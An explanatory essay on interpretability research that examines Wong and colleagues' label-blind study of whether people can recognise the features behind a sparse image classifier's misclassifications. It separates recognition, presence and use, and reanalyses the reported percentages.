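# Can people identify the feature behind a model's misclassification, and what does above-chance performance show?

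## Background: features, wrong predictions and three claims about them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "chessboard". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on photographs that people have already labelled. Since nobody wrote their rules by hand, nobody can look up the reason when one makes a mistake. Interpretability research tries to recover such reasons from the numbers inside the network, and one way to check a proposed reason is to show it to people. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) showed people photographs that a network had misclassified, each next to pictures of two of the network's internal features. They withheld every class name and asked which picture matched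 the photograph. If people beat guessing at a task like this, they have recognised something, but it takes more care to establish what they recognised and how it relates to the mistake.

### From photograph to label

Researchers commonly split an image classifier into a feature extractor and a classifier that works on the features, as *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) describes. Wong and colleagues call the second part the decision layer.

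The feature extractor makes up nearly all of the network. It turns the pixels into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50, the network in their experiment. Each number is a deep feature, and its value for a particular photograph is its activation. The activation rises when the photograph contains a certain pattern, such as fur, a wheel or a texture that has no name. In the design that *QPM* (2025) describes, the extractor computes a small grid of values for each feature, one per region of the image, and averages them into a single number. The average reflects the pattern's overall strength but not its position. During training, the extractor learns whichever patterns help the network produce the right labels; nobody picks them.

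The decision layer is much simpler. For every class it holds one weight per feature. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_i W_{c,i}\, f_i(x) + b_c$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $W_{c,i}$ is the weight from this feature to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the constant for that class. The model predicts the class with the highest score $s_c$. The product $W_{c,i}\, f_i(x)$ is the feature's contribution to the class, and a negative weight makes the feature count against the class.

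Suppose a photograph shows a teapot on a chequered tablecloth, and the classifier returns "chessboard". With four invented features and the constants set to zero, the sum might run like this:

| Pattern that raises the feature | Activation | Weight for "chessboard" | Contribution to "chessboard" | Weight for "teapot" | Contribution to "teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and light squares | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
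| Small upright objects on a flat surface | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished wood | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved spout | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Score | | | 10 | | 5 |

Because the last step is addition, anyone with access to the weights can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to each class. It is harder to tell why the extractor set the squares feature to 2 on this photograph, because that depends on millions of weights in earlier layers.

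Real decision layers are also much harder to read than the table. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, there are about two million weights, and each class score is the sum of many small contributions. Wong and colleagues therefore retrained the decision layer to be sparse, so that each class depends on only a few dozen features. More recent classifiers use even fewer features. *MonoQPM* (2026) builds on a design that typically gives each class at most five features, with weights of only 0 or 1, so a class score is the sum of a few activations.

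A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the image's label in the dataset, which is called the true class. A sensible prediction can still count as an error if the person who labelled the photograph made a mistake, or if the photograph shows two objects whose classes are both on the list of options.

### How to show a feature to a person

An activation of 2 means nothing to a viewer, so experimenters have to turn the feature into pictures.

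Feature visualisation makes a synthetic image that activates the feature as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and keep adjusting the pixels in whichever direction raises the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial x}$$

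where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Run without restraint, this procedure tends to produce fine-grained static that activates the feature enormously and resembles nothing. Practitioners add constraints to prevent that. They penalise fine grain, or they demand that the image keep its effect when someone shifts or rotates it slightly, or they pull it towards realistic photographs with the help of a second trained model. The last of these gives the most lifelike pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it can then be unclear which parts of a picture came from the feature and which from the helper. The craft is still unfinished: *VITAL* (2025), which proposes a newer method, acknowledges that every method it compares, its own included, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

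The other way is to run a large collection of ordinary photographs through the network and show the ones with the highest activations. These natural example images are easy to take in, but each contains many things at once. If all the top examples show dogs on grass, the viewer cannot tell whether the feature responds to the fur or to the grass. Synthetic images are less prone to this problem, because optimisation does not favour grass unless it raises the activation, but photographs are more varied. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron (a single unit inside a network) whose synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Further synthetic images, made to differ from one another, suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with about the right colour and texture. Another neuron responded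 to cats, foxes and car bodies.

So a picture of a feature may show only one of the things that activate it, and it shows the feature at an extreme. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, mention the criticism that maximally activating images can leave out patterns that bring a feature to, say, 70% of its maximum. This matters for misclassified photographs because they were not taken to maximize any feature.

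### Forced choice and the chance level

In a forced-choice task, a person must pick one of a fixed set of options and cannot answer "I don't know". For example, Borowski and colleagues showed participants reference images for a feature, then asked which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the chance level is 50%. The researchers also ran trials without reference images to measure how well participants did without them.

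The chance level is the score to expect from people who have no information about what the experiment tests, and it doesn't have to be one divided by the number of options. For example, if people choose between a crisp picture of squares and a muddy brown swirl, many will choose the squares whatever the photograph shows. If the squares are the correct answer, the score will be well above 50% without anyone matching a picture to the photograph. Tasks that let people tick every picture that matches have no natural chance level, because someone who ticks everything never misses a correct one. In both cases the experimenter has to measure the baseline, usually by swapping in a feature that played no known part in the error and counting how often people choose it.

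The number of trials also matters. Someone guessing between two options gets at least 8 out of 10 right about one time in eighteen, but at least 80 out of 100 less than one time in a billion. An accuracy of 52% over 100,000 independent trials would also rule out pure guessing, though people would be doing only slightly better than chance.

### The trouble with prior knowledge

Someone who is shown a photograph of a dog and asked whether the model labelled it "dog" or "sofa" will answer "dog", and will be right whenever the model is right. If the model labels nine photographs in ten correctly, this person scores 90% by recognising dogs, without having learned anything about the model. Any explanation printed next to the photograph is then wrongly credited for the score.

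Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, deal with this by choosing test items so that the model is right on half and wrong on half. Someone who always names the true class then scores only 50%. But people can still use other knowledge to predict the model's errors. For example, someone who has noticed that huskies look like wolves can guess that a model that misclassifies a husky will probably call it a wolf.

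Withholding the class names is safer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) left class labels out of *HIVE* because people who see them may use them to choose the correct prediction and ignore the explanations. They also used photographs of bird species, which most people cannot name. A task is label-blind when annotators learn neither the true class nor the predicted class.

An explanation can reveal a class name that the experimenter has hidden. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when the guessers are language models and the explanations are words. The experimenter replaces "surgeon" with "Class_0", then supplies an explanation that contains the word "surgeon". A visualisation can also reveal the name, as when an obvious snout gives away "dog". This is a problem if the experiment tests whether people can predict the model,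 because the snout is a shortcut, but not if it only tests whether they can find the pattern in the photograph, because spotting the snout is then the task.

### Recognition, presence and use

In the teapot example, an annotator sees the photograph and a visualisation full of dark and light squares, and reports that they match. Concluding from this that the tablecloth fooled the classifier combines separate claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

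*Recognition* is the claim that people more often judge that the pattern in the picture appears in the photograph than that an unrelated pattern does. *Presence* is the claim that the pattern is in the photograph and is what raised the feature's activation. *Use* is the claim that the wrong answer depended on the feature, so the classifier would have given a different answer without it.

Recognition can hold without presence. Suppose a slatted blind hangs behind the teapot, and the annotator matches the visualisation to the tablecloth, as nearly anyone would. When an experimenter covers the tablecloth with a grey patch, the activation stays at 2. When the patch covers the blind instead, the activation drops to 0. The feature responds to any fine alternation of dark and light, but the visualisation happened to show only a chequered version, and the squares on this cloth are too large to register.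 This sort of mismatch arises more easily in some kinds of network. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, explain that vision transformers, a widely used type, mix information across the whole image, so evidence credited to one region may have come from another.

If there is no blind and the tablecloth activates the squares feature, the claim of presence is true, but the claim of use can still be false. Setting the squares feature to zero in the table above lowers the score for "chessboard" from 10 to 6 and leaves "teapot" at 5, so the classifier still returns "chessboard". The squares contributed more than any other feature, but the error did not depend on them because the upright objects and the polished wood were together enough to produce it. Zeroing a feature and recomputing the prediction is the basic test of use.

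In a more extreme case, the feature has no weight at all. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) imagines an internal representation in two parts, where one part holds a model of the world and the output is computed only from the other. A feature for the teapot's blue glaze could likewise be highly active but have zero weight for both classes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the gap between the information a network represents and the information its computation uses as a general hazard of the field. They advise removing or changing the information and checking whether the later stages change as expected.

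Use holds if the polished wood in the teapot scene is replaced with plastic, so that the wood feature drops to zero. The classifier still makes the same mistake, scoring "chessboard" 7 and "teapot" 5, but zeroing the squares feature now lowers "chessboard" to 3 and flips the prediction to "teapot". The tablecloth, the visualisation and presumably the annotator's answer are the same in both scenes. The error depends on the squares only in the altered scene, so we cannot tell from the answer alone whether use holds.

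Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a more general argument of this kind. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they hold that human judgement measures only plausibility. They argue that better user performance does not show faithfulness either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look better and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to the model's computation.

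They target people's judgments of how good an explanation is, and matching a pattern to a photograph is not such a judgment. A match is still good evidence of recognition. It is probably some evidence of presence too, since a pattern that many strangers independently find in a photograph is likely to be there. It doesn't show that the pattern raised the activation, and evidence of use has to come from the model.

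Conversely, an error can depend on a feature whose pattern nobody could find in the photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the neuron's activation. In their illustration, the absence of another breed's snout is part of a model's evidence for "Irish setter". Standard feature visualisation does not reveal this, because an image that maximises the neuron's activation omits the snout. An annotator who searches the photograph for a matching pattern may find none, even if zeroing the feature would change the prediction.

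## How the label-blind comparison of two features was built

Evidence that a model uses a feature has to come from the model, so Wong and colleagues gathered it before they showed anyone a photograph. For their misclassification study, they kept only errors that they could correct by setting a single feature to zero. They also needed a network whose features people could recognize and a decision layer simple enough that one feature could plausibly explain a mistake.

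### A network whose features people can recognise

Feature visualisation works badly on the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried it on standard ResNet-50s without the usual constraints on the image. They easily raised the activations, but the results often looked much like the starting images or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Adding constraints made the images look better, but the features were still not recognisable.

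They got much better pictures from adversarially trained networks. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small to notice that nevertheless makes a network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training builds such changes into the training. Ordinary training searches for network settings $\theta$ that make the average error (the loss $L$) small. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

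$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training photograph, $y$ is its label, and $\varepsilon$ limits the total size of the change. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in this way on ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They set $\varepsilon$ to 3 and approximated the worst change with three steps of gradient search per image. If a change of this size were spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would alter each colour value by less than 1% of its range.

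Faint pixel patterns don't help a network trained this way much, because a tiny change can erase them. The patterns that remain useful tend to be visible to people. When Engstrom and colleagues maximised a feature of such a network directly, the same recognisable pattern emerged whichever image they started from. It also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most. Since they used no constraints or helper model, the pattern had to come from the network.

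Their evidence is pictures for the reader to look at. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, later tested the advantage on people, using the two-photograph task of Borowski and colleagues. With synthetic reference images, participants did substantially better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on a normal one. They did far better still with ordinary photographs as reference images. The features tested came from many layers of each network, so the result applies only roughly to the last layer.

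Photographs could have revealed the class that a label-blind study needs to hide. For example, the photographs that most activate a feature for "chessboard" often show chessboards.

Adversarial training made the model's features easier to recognise but lowered its accuracy. With a dense decision layer, the adversarially trained ImageNet model in Wong and colleagues' paper labels 61.2% of test photographs correctly, against 74.0% for the standard model. The errors in the study therefore come from the less accurate model. A standard model may make many of its errors because of patterns that nobody would recognise in a picture.

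### About 39 features per class

Adversarial training does nothing to shrink the decision layer, so Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse one to the same feature extractor. They used the elastic net, a standard statistical method that penalises large weights. It finds the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

$$\text{loss}(W,b) + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|W\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|W\|_1\right)$$

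The loss measures how badly the layer fits the training labels, $\|W\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. The absolute-value term makes the layer sparse, because a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The squared term doesn't have this effect, because a very small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty once squared. The study's code, which Wong and Santurkar (2021) released as *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers*, sets $\alpha$ to 0.99 by default, so nearly the whole penalty falls on absolute values.

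$\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Wong and colleagues started from a value so high that every weight was zero and lowered it over 100 values, refitting the layer each time. They then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out photographs was within 5% of the best. The layer in the misclassification study classifies 57.65% of test photographs correctly and uses an average of 39.18 of the 2,048 features per class.

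A short list of features is only useful if it accounts for most of what the layer does. To check this, Wong and colleagues restricted decision layers to the ten features with the largest weights for each class. On the adversarially trained network, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0% for the dense layer, but only from 60.0% to 45.8% for a sparse layer similar to the one in the study. The ten features therefore account for much more of the sparse layer's behaviour than the dense layer's, though not all of it.

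The retrained model also differs from the original. It may misclassify a photograph that the dense layer would have classified correctly, and when both are wrong, different features may be responsible.

### Picking one feature for each class

Take a misclassified photograph $x$ with true class $l$ and predicted class $p$. Wong and colleagues gave every feature the score

$$\gamma_i = W_{p,i}\, f_i(x) - W_{l,i}\, f_i(x)$$

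which is its contribution to the predicted class minus its contribution to the true class. The feature with the highest score is the predicted-class feature, $f_p$. The feature with the lowest score is the true-class feature, $f_l$.

An invented photograph with three active features and no constants shows how this works:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for predicted class | Weight for true class | Score γ |
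|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| Sum | | | | 0.6 |

Feature A is $f_p$ and feature B is $f_l$. The predicted class gets 2.4 and the true class 1.8, so the predicted class leads by 0.6, which is also the sum of the two features' scores. If we set A to zero, the predicted class drops to 0.6 and the true class to 1.6, so the true class leads by 1.0. Zeroing a feature subtracts its whole score from the predicted class's lead, so zeroing A puts the true class ahead whenever A's score is larger than that lead.

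The model in the paper often confuses "pier" with "suspension bridge", and its sparse layer uses several of the same features for both. Because the score is a difference, a feature with equal weights for the two classes scores zero however active it is, so the method picks features that tell the classes apart.

The paper's main text describes the pair more loosely, as the top activated feature for each class. The formula can rank a feature first even if it doesn't support the predicted class. If A had a weight of 0 for the predicted class and −0.8 for the true class, its score would still be 1.6, though the pattern would be evidence against "teapot" and have no bearing on "chessboard".

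The score also favours features that responded to this particular photograph, since a feature with an activation of zero gets a score of zero.

### Which errors reached the annotators

For each error, Wong and colleagues set $f_p$ to zero and recomputed the prediction. If the prediction changed to the true class, they called the feature "problematic" and kept the photograph as a candidate. The teapot on polished wood would have failed this test because the classifier still returned "chessboard" without the squares, while the same scene on plastic would have passed.

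The real test is harder to pass than the three-feature example suggests, because the true class must also score higher than the 998 other classes. If zeroing the squares changed the prediction from "chessboard" to "tray", the photograph would not qualify.

The paper gives two figures for the share of errors that zeroing the top feature repairs. The appendix reports 5,673 errors, or 26% of the total. The main text gives "over 30%", as does *Debuggable Deep Networks*, the team's blog post about the work. The appendix's figures are consistent with each other, since a model that is right on 57.65% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs makes about 21,200 errors, and 5,673 is a little under 27% of those. To exceed 30%, the count would have to be above 6,350. The higher figure could come from a different sparse layer, or from counting errors that any single feature repairs, not only the top-scoring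 one, but Wong and colleagues don't explain it. The annotators' photographs came from the 5,673.

The paper also does not specify whether the 5,673 came from setting the standardised activation or the original activation to zero. Before fitting the sparse layer, Wong and Santurkar's released code standardises every activation by subtracting the feature's average over the training photographs and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then means an average amount of the pattern, whereas zero on the original scale means no activation at all. Suppose that A's activation of 2.0 is a standardised value, and that the average and standard deviation of its original activations are equal. An original activation of zero is then −1 on the standardised scale, and using this value in the example gives the true class a lead of 1.8 instead of 1.0. Zeroing the original activation is thus the more drastic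 change and would probably repair more errors.

Standardised values can be negative, which complicates the choice of $f_p$. An activation of −2 with weights of −0.9 and −0.1 also gives a score of 1.6, although the pattern is unusually weak in the photograph. A visualisation that maximises this feature would show people a pattern that isn't in the photograph. Wong and colleagues describe their features as strongly activated, so they may have avoided such cases, but the formula alone does not rule them out.

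Annotators saw only errors where zeroing $f_p$ brought back the true class. As far as zeroing can show, the wrong answer in each of these cases depended on $f_p$, so the annotators' task tested whether people can recognise the pattern. They never saw the other three-quarters or so of the model's errors, where zeroing the top feature was not enough to bring back the true class. Errors with many small causes may well be harder for people to make sense of.

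### What the annotators saw and answered

From the 5,673 photographs, Wong and colleagues drew 1,330 at random. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid $0.03 per task. Each task showed one photograph and the visualisations of two features. With equal probability, the pair was either

- the true-class feature $f_l$ and the predicted-class feature $f_p$, or
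- the true-class feature $f_l$ and a control feature $f_r$, drawn at random from all 2,048.

The first instruction was "Select all the patterns that match the image shown on the left." Annotators had to select at least one pattern, and were told to select both only if they strongly believed that both looked similar to the photograph. Those who selected both were then asked, "Which of the two patterns matches the given image better according to you?" Last, they rated their confidence from 0 to 3.

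Annotators could not answer "neither". Those who saw no resemblance still had to choose a picture, so some of the selections must be guesses. Annotators were asked to select both pictures only when sure, which pushes people towards a single choice, and a picture selected alone automatically counts as the better match. They did not have to point to the part of the photograph where they saw the pattern, and they could select a picture just because of a shared colour.

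The control feature is the baseline for these selections, but it differs from $f_p$ in more than its role in the error. Wong and colleagues chose $f_p$ partly for how active it is on this photograph, and a random feature is probably much less active there. They also observed that the features a sparse layer adds first look more closely related to their class, so the picture of a random feature may be harder to recognise. A stricter control would be a feature equally active on the photograph but with no weight for either class, such as the blue glaze on the teapot.

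Five annotators did each task. Wong and colleagues threw out individual responses with no selection, and all responses from anyone who left more than 80% of tasks blank. They kept a task only if at least two annotators had made a selection, and chose its final answer by a majority vote weighted by confidence. If the confidence ratings serve as weights, two people who choose $f_l$ with confidence 1 lose to one person who chooses $f_p$ with confidence 3.

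The study's percentages are shares of photographs, not of people, and voting moves them away from 50%. Suppose five equally confident annotators each independently prefer $f_p$ with a probability of 60%. The majority then prefers it for 68% of photographs. If each annotator prefers a control feature with a probability of 30%, the majority prefers it for 16%. Voting reduces noise, but it also makes the gap between $f_p$ and the control look wider than it is in individual answers.

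These exclusions remove people who leave tasks blank, but not people who click at random. Zimmermann and colleagues, who recruited on the same marketplace, added practice trials and test questions with obvious answers. With these and other checks, they rejected more than 57,000 of over 130,000 responses. Random clicking would have made $f_p$ and the control look more alike, so it is more likely to have hidden part of an effect in the 2021 study than to have created one.

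### What hiding the labels prevents

The annotators saw neither the model's answer nor the label. An annotator who knew that the model had answered "chessboard" would look for squares in the photograph and probably find some, and one who knew that the label was "teapot" could select the picture with a spout and ignore everything else. The instructions mentioned only an image and "patterns", not a classifier or a mistake, so the annotators also had no reason to wonder what might fool a machine.

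The annotators could still recognise the teapot. The true-class feature, $f_l$, is usually related to the labelled object, so people who look for the picture that resembles the main object will tend to select it. In the extreme case Wong and colleagues describe, where the labels suit the photographs and the model uses meaningful features for every class, annotators should select $f_l$ every time. Everyday knowledge of objects therefore makes people less likely to choose the predicted-class feature, $f_p$. The annotators nevertheless judged $f_p$ the better match for about 60% of the photographs, which knowledge of the labelled object is unlikely to explain.

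This reasoning fails when the photograph also contains an object of the predicted class. If a real chessboard lies next to the teapot and the dataset's only label is "teapot", annotators see the chessboard and select the squares, using knowledge that the design should neutralise. The model's answer is also a fair description of the photograph. The same happens if the label is wrong. Hiding the class names doesn't prevent this, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the errors are of this kind.

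Similar classes fall somewhere in between. If the model calls a pier a suspension bridge, an annotator who sees a long structure over water may think both visualisations fit. Knowledge of objects then gives the annotator little reason to prefer either, so the choice depends on details or on which visualisation is clearer.

### The sister task: predicting the model for an unnamed class

The misclassification study has no right answer, because preferring $f_l$ is not a mistake. Wong and colleagues ran another label-blind experiment that does have one. They told annotators that an AI had learned to recognise one type of object, without naming it, and showed them five patterns that the AI looks for, each with its importance from 0 to 100. The annotators then chose which of three photographs was most likely to match the object. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest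 probability of the unnamed class.

Wong and colleagues picked 100 classes at random and made ten tasks per class for the sparse decision layer and ten for the dense one, 2,000 in all. The five features were drawn at random from those with more than 5% of the largest weight for the class. One photograph came from between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the model's ranking for that class, one from between the 98th and 99th, and one from the top 0.01%, so even the wrong options were somewhat relevant. Five annotators did each task, and a confidence-weighted vote again decided the answer. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

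| Source of the right photograph | Accuracy, sparse layer | Accuracy, dense layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63.0% | 35.6% |
| The unnamed class | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Another class | 57.3% | 30.6% |

People shown five pictures could predict the model's behaviour well above chance with the sparse layer, but barely above chance with the dense layer. Part of the difference may come from how much of each layer they saw. Five pictures cover about an eighth of the features that the sparse layer uses for an average class, but a much smaller fraction of those that contribute to a score in the dense layer. The poor result for the dense layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its individual features are harder to recognise.

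Annotators could still draw on prior knowledge in this setup. Someone who sees feathers and a beak in the visualisations can infer that the class is some kind of bird and choose the photograph of a bird. Consistent with this, accuracy was higher for both layers when the right photograph belonged to the unnamed class. Wong and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate their case when they say that the setup prevents annotators from succeeding through prior knowledge, since the visualisations were their only information about the class.

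The tasks in which the right photograph came from another class are a better test, because even a correct guess of the class would not identify the answer. Judging from the averages, these made up about three-fifths of the tasks for the sparse layer, and people got 57.3% of them right. But a photograph from another class that ranks in the top 0.01% for "egret" may well show a heron, and an annotator who had only worked out "some kind of bird" would often choose it.

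## What the results of the label-blind comparison support

Wong and colleagues report four percentages from the misclassification study. Each is a share of photographs, with the annotators' votes already combined.

| Picture shown beside the true-class feature | Selected as a match | Judged the better match |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-class feature | 70.70% ± 3.62 | 60.12% ± 3.77 |
| Random control feature | 16.63% ± 2.91 | 10.58% ± 2.35 |

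Annotators clearly treated the two kinds of picture differently. The conclusions this supports depend on how many photographs each figure is based on, what the figures leave out, and which comparison is used.

### Reading the four percentages

The paper doesn't give the number of photographs in each row or explain the margins. If the margins are 95% intervals from the usual normal approximation, they reveal the number. For a share $p$ with margin $h$,

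$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

For the first figure this gives $3.84 \times 0.707 \times 0.293 / 0.0362^2 \approx 607$. The other three give about 648, 629 and 658. The two figures in each row should give the same number, so the margins probably come from a slightly different method, such as resampling. All four results are close to but below 665, half of the 1,330 photographs, presumably because a few tasks dropped out for lack of answers.

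The calculation also shows that the percentages, including the 60.12%, cover all the photographs in a row, not just those for which annotators selected both pictures and so answered the "better match" question. A margin of 2.35 requires about 658 photographs. Annotators selected the control for only 16.63% of the photographs in its row, or about 110, so they can have answered the question for no more than that.

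The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the margins. The formula treats every photograph as an independent trial, but one annotator could do many tasks, and the same feature can be behind many errors.

Because annotators had to select at least one picture, each row's two percentages also determine some outcomes that the paper doesn't list. If annotators selected the predicted-class feature for 70.70% of photographs, they selected only the true-class feature for the other 29.30%. If they preferred the predicted-class feature for 60.12%, then they selected both features but preferred the true-class one for 10.58% (70.70 − 60.12).

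| Outcome | Beside the predicted-class feature | Beside the control |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true-class feature selected | 29.30% | 83.37% |
| Both selected, true-class feature better | 10.58% | 6.05% |
| Other feature better, alone or out of both | 60.12% | 10.58% |

(The two 10.58% figures match by coincidence.) This arithmetic also holds under majority voting. Anyone who prefers a picture has also selected it, so if a majority prefers a picture, a majority has also selected it.

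The last row of the table cannot be split any further. Annotators may have selected both pictures for anywhere from 10.58% to 70.70% of the photographs, and the share for which they selected the true-class feature at all could be from 39.88% to 100%. There is therefore no exact figure for the true-class feature to compare with the 70.70%. The true-class share could be higher than 70.70%, although that is less likely because annotators were told to select both pictures only when sure.

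### Three things to compare 60% with

Annotators favoured the predicted-class feature. If they had no overall preference between the two features, a split as uneven as 60 to 40 over about 650 photographs would occur less than once in a million studies.

This figure is weak evidence of how well people recognise features, because neither answer is wrong. If a photograph clearly contains both a spout and a chequered cloth, a perfect observer would see both and choose the more prominent one. The selection of photographs also affects the figure. Wong and colleagues kept an error only if the predicted-class feature's score was larger than the predicted class's lead, and they required nothing similar of the true-class feature. With a different selection of errors, the figure might drop below 50% even if people were just as good at the task. We also can't assume that uninformed people would score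 50%, because participants in a related task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) scored 60% without any reference images.

The control is a much better baseline for recognition. It measures how often annotators prefer a picture with no particular connection to the photograph, under the same instructions and the same requirement to choose something. The gap between the two rows is 49.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 if the rows are independent. For selecting the picture at all, the gap is 54.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6.

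The control also limits how much of the result could come from guessing. Someone guessing between two pictures would choose the control half the time, so even if every preference for the control was a guess, guesses decided only about 21% of the photographs. The other half of those guesses would account for about 10.6 of the 60.12 points in the other row.

Wong and colleagues would expect annotators to choose the true-class feature 100% of the time in the ideal case, where labels are apt and features are meaningful. Comparing the results with that figure tests the dataset and the model more than the annotators. Annotators selected the true-class feature for at least 89.42% of the photographs when it appeared beside the control, which is close to 100%, but preferred it for only 39.88% when it appeared beside the predicted-class feature.

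The photographs in both rows came at random from the same pool, so the true-class pictures should have suited them equally well. The fall from 89% to 40% therefore suggests that the true-class picture usually looked acceptable when there was no better one beside it. The 89% is partly inflated, since nearly any picture looks like a match next to an irrelevant one. Labels are also sometimes wrong. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) identified 150 images out of 10,000 whose official label no annotator had selected.

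### From a selection to a pattern in the photograph

Wong and colleagues conclude that, because the annotators did not know the classes, the high share of selections indicates that they "actually believe this pattern is present in the image". Their blog post, *Debuggable Deep Networks*, makes the stronger claim that people can identify the patterns that trigger the features behind the errors. That claim is about what raised an activation inside the network, which the annotators' beliefs aren't enough to establish.

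Hiding the classes rules out selections prompted by a class name. But the instructions asked only for pictures that were "visually similar to the image", so an annotator could follow them and select a picture for its colour alone, without judging whether any particular pattern was there. The control corrects for selections made for no reason, but not for matches on colour or texture, because a feature that is active on a photograph is more likely than a random one to share its colours.

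A better argument for presence does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The scoring formula used activations and weights to pick one feature out of 2,048. The annotators saw only a photograph and two visualisations, yet they selected the formula's choice far more often than a random feature. Something in the photographs must connect the two selections, and the obvious candidate is a visible pattern that raises the feature's activation and also appears in its visualisation. The visualisations therefore carry information about what activates these features, even in photographs that the model misclassifies.

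This claim seems right for the set of photographs as a whole, but it is much weaker for any single photograph, because the connection could be quite coarse. For example, if the model mistakes a husky for a malamute, the predicted-class picture might show pointed ears and grey fur, and the control something like a wheel. An annotator will choose the ears and fur, even if the activation on this photograph came from the snow behind the dog. Wong and colleagues did not cover parts of the photographs to find out which parts raised the activation.

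### Why the annotators add nothing to the case for use

Zeroing the predicted-class feature had already restored the correct answer for every photograph in the study, including the 29.30% for which annotators selected only the true-class feature. The errors in that group depended on the predicted-class feature as much as the others did, but annotators didn't pick its picture.

The study contained only errors that depend on the feature, so the annotators' answers could not have distinguished these from errors that don't. The evidence that the model uses the feature comes from arithmetic on the model, and it would be just as strong if the annotators had never selected the predicted-class feature. Their answers are a separate finding, though it is easy to mistake them for evidence of use.

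Work on verbal explanations illustrates how a phrase can fit an image without identifying what the model used to classify it. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) criticise methods that explain a classification with whichever phrases best fit the image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text suits a picture. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, two such methods produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". The photograph did contain seeds, but seeds don't distinguish a brambling from the many other birds that eat them.

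Yamauchi and colleagues then moved the classifier's features a small step in the direction of each phrase and calculated the change in the class score. On a ResNet-50, moving toward the top phrase from one similarity-based method lowered the score for 39% of images. The phrases came from software and the directions are estimates that rely on CLIP, so this figure doesn't predict how often human annotators' descriptions would lower the score. But a description can evidently fit an image well even when moving toward it lowers the score of the class it is supposed to explain.

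### A control matched on activation

A random feature is probably inactive on the photograph, so the whole 54-point gap could come from this difference in activity. The 2021 study cannot show whether it does.

It needs a feature that is active but not responsible for the misclassification. For each photograph, the experimenter would look for a feature with zero weight for both the true and the predicted class. This feature's activation would have to be as unusual as the predicted-class feature's, with each judged against its own typical values, because an activation of 2 may be ordinary for one feature and extreme for another.

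Sparse decision layers make such features easy to find. With about 39 features per class, two classes use at most about 78, which leaves about 1,970 that neither class uses. Each feature is in its own top 1% on one photograph in a hundred, so on an average photograph about 20 of the 1,970 will be that strongly active. The experimenter should still zero the chosen feature and check that the prediction stays the same, because the feature might have a negative weight for a third class, and zeroing it could then change the prediction to that class.

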